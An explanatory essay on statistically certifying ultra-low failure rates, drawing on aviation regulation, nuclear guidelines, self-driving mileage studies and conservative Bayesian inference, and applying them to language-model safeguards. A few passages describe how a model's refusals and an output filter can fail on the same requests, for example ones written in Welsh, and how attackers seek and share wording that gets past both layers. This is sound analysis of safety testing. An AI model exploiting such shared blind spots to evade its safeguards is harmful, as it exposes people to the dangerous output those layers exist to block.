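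Computers have since become fast enough to make very long simulated tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that the doubt then moves to whether the simulator and the program that judges the results can be trusted. If the simulator never produces a certain kind of sensor fault, testers learn nothing from a billion simulated hours about how the software would handle it.

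### What regulators accept instead

The FAA recognises that exhaustive testing of complex, connected systems may be impossible or impractical. It lets manufacturers instead use "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The process must be more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. For software, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and its European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), accept the industry standard DO-178 as one way to comply.

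The committee that wrote the standard tried to set numerical limits on software errors. It set none because it concluded that the available methods did not give trustworthy enough results. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it.

The FAA has kept the numbers from the Concorde programme on the grounds that aircraft remain acceptably safe in service. That record supports the approach as a whole but does not show which parts of it work. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was still little hard evidence that the recommended practices made software more reliable, and that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

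Regulators also limit how much can depend on one component. Under the FAA rules, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not allow a plant's safety case to rely on critical software failing less than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can check that figure with about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a plant that needs a lower failure rate has to add a separate safety mechanism.

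### Driving 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

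n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

Stricter questions take billions of miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion, enough to expect 96 deaths. To show that the cars are safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock require the upper confidence limit on the cars' death rate to fall below the human rate. If H is the human rate and λ the cars' true rate, this takes about

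n = λ · [1.645/(H − λ)]²

miles. For cars that are 20% safer, the formula gives 5 billion miles, and even then the test has only about an even chance of succeeding.

A bigger improvement is much easier to show. Suppose the cars cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, whose rate in 2024 was 1.20 per 100 million miles. A test that allows up to two deaths in 525 million miles would pass these cars 87% of the time, but would pass cars no safer than human drivers only 5% of the time.

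### What Waymo's miles can show

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all of whom work for Waymo, wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (December 2025) that very few companies had driven enough miles for statistical tests. To their knowledge, only Waymo had released both crash data and mileage for its fleet. US regulators require companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders usually can't calculate a crash rate.

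Scanlon and colleagues cite an analysis of about 57 million automated miles. The table shows what human drivers would average over that distance, using the 2024 death rate and Kalra and Paddock's 2013 rates for injuries and crashes:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed at 95% confidence | Expected from human drivers in 57 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.20 | 250 million | 0.7 |
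| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 44 |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 108 |

57 million miles is enough to compare injuries and crashes. Cars that injured people half as often as human drivers would average 22 injuries instead of 44, too large a gap to attribute to chance. But it is less than a quarter of the distance needed for deaths. Human drivers would cover 57 million miles without a death about half the time, so a record with no deaths would be weak evidence that the cars were safer.

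Minor crashes are the most common outcome but the hardest to compare fairly, because people don't report many of them. Kalra and Paddock give an estimated true rate of 382 crashes per 100 million miles, twice the reported rate. An automated car's sensors record its collisions, so comparing its full record with police reports of human drivers' crashes would make the car look worse than it is.

The benchmark also has to match where the cars drive. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of one automated fleet in San Francisco. At first the fleet drove mainly in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch it moved into denser areas, and the expected crash rate for human drivers on its routes rose to over 30% above the county average. Comparing the fleet with that average would have overstated its safety relative to human drivers before the launch and understated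 it afterwards.

### Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards

Testing safeguards separately might avoid these enormous tests. Suppose a chatbot has two layers of protection against dangerous requests. The model usually refuses them, and a filter checks its answers. If each layer misses one dangerous request in 1,000 and the layers fail independently, both miss only one in a million. Certifying each layer at 10⁻³ takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so 6,000 trials could replace the 3 million needed to test both layers together.

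But the same requests may be hard for both layers. Suppose that 1% of dangerous requests are hard, and that each layer misses a tenth of those and catches all the others. Each layer still misses one request in 1,000 overall, but together they miss one in 10,000, which is 100 times more than independence predicts. If one dangerous request in 1,000 is in Welsh, and both layers miss all of those and nothing else, the filter adds no protection.

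In general, if p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' average failure rates, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their chances of missing a particular request, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive when the same requests are hard for both layers. It can also be negative if each layer is strong where the other is weak, and the pair then fails less often than independence predicts. A developer therefore gains more from a filter that works differently from the model than from one that merely has a low failure rate.

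Software engineers tried a similar approach by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs. The system fails when at least two versions fail on the same run, which happens in about 3 × 10⁻¹² of runs if the versions fail independently. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If they don't fail independently, the system's chance of failure could be as high as about 1% per hour.

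In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the average version failed on 0.07% of them, according to Butler and Finelli. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. Joint failures were much more common than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

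One reason is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never communicate. Still, *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that using several versions gives some gain in reliability over a single version.

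A test of feasible length can't confirm that very reliable systems fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, two software versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the real rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures. The FAA therefore counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Manufacturers have to look for shared causes, such as a fire that damages two systems or a mistake in the specification for both.

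AI safeguards call for similar caution. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found that a model judge tends to repeat its mistakes when asked about the same item again. Two different models may share fewer mistakes, but they may well have some of the same blind spots if their developers trained them on similar data.

Testing the layers together is safer. If the model misses one dangerous request in 1,000, the tester can collect the missed requests and check whether the filter catches them. To certify a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁶, the filter must catch all of about 3,000 such requests. Finding that many by plain sampling takes 3 million trials, so this method reduces the number of test runs for the filter but not for the model. Even then, the result covers only requests like those in the sample, while an attacker will search for one that gets past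 both layers.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which Strigini says RAND's conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is how far the cars have driven without an accident. Engineers usually have other evidence, such as how carefully they designed and checked the system. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice of this kind is evidence that the software has no faults, not that its failure rate is below a given number.

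Conservative Bayesian inference combines that evidence with a clean test. The assessor has to state only one prior belief, the probability θ that the system is free of dangerous faults. If the system is faulty and fails at a rate p, then after n clean trials the assessor's probability of a failure on the next trial is

(1 − θ) · p(1 − p)^n / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

An ordinary Bayesian would also have to say how likely each value of p is, but the conservative method uses whichever value gives the worst answer. A high failure rate would probably have shown up in the test, and a very low one does little harm, so the worst value is close to 1/n.

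With a θ of 90% and 1,000 clean trials, the conservative method puts the chance of failure on the next trial at about 4 × 10⁻⁵ at most. An assessor who started by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would put it at about 10⁻³. To bring the figure down to 10⁻⁶, that assessor would need about a million clean trials. The conservative method would need about 39,000 with a θ of 90%, or about 280,000 with a θ of 50%.

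Most of the saving therefore comes from the prior, which needs its own evidence. That evidence could come from the record of earlier systems built with the same methods. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, someone who started with no opinion should put the next project's probability of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight. But if success means being free of dangerous faults, the developer needs long service records to know that the earlier projects succeeded. The new system also has to be similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that.

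Hardly anyone would give a current language model a 90% chance of never producing a harmful answer, so the method offers little help with the model itself. It is better suited to small pieces of conventional software around the model, such as code that stops an agent from spending more than a set amount. Engineers can inspect that code and sometimes prove it correct. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that mathematical verification is practical only if engineers design the system with it in mind.

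### How far the comparison with language models goes

The comparison with aircraft and self-driving cars works best for long agent tasks. Certifying a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ for three-day tasks would cost about $900 million, so developers, like aircraft manufacturers, must choose between a test they can't afford and indirect evidence. Chat replies are much cheaper to test, and a harmful answer in a private test need not hurt anyone, whereas a failure in a road test can kill someone.

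Self-driving cars also have a natural standard to meet, the safety record of human drivers. No equivalent figure exists for how often a chatbot may help someone build a weapon, so its developer has to choose and justify a limit before deciding how many tests to run.

A language model's clean record is harder to extend to new uses because the model's inputs are open-ended. Manufacturers certify an aircraft for a defined range of flying conditions, and a car company can choose the streets where its cars operate. But a chatbot's users can ask for anything, in any language, and their requests change as they learn what the model can do.

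Deliberate misuse is another difference. The FAA's system safety guidance excludes sabotage from the external events it covers, which are mainly things like lightning, ice and bird strikes. Those events happen regardless of an aircraft's weak points, but people who want dangerous instructions look for wording that works and share it, so a failure that is rare in random traffic can become common within days.

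New versions can also make old evidence out of date. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, the FAA expects it at least to assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. Engineers can sometimes show that a change leaves most of a system untouched, but retraining a language model can change its behaviour on almost any request. A developer that replaced its model every two months would have to run 50,000 agent tasks a day to certify that each version's failure rate was below 10⁻⁶ before replacing it.
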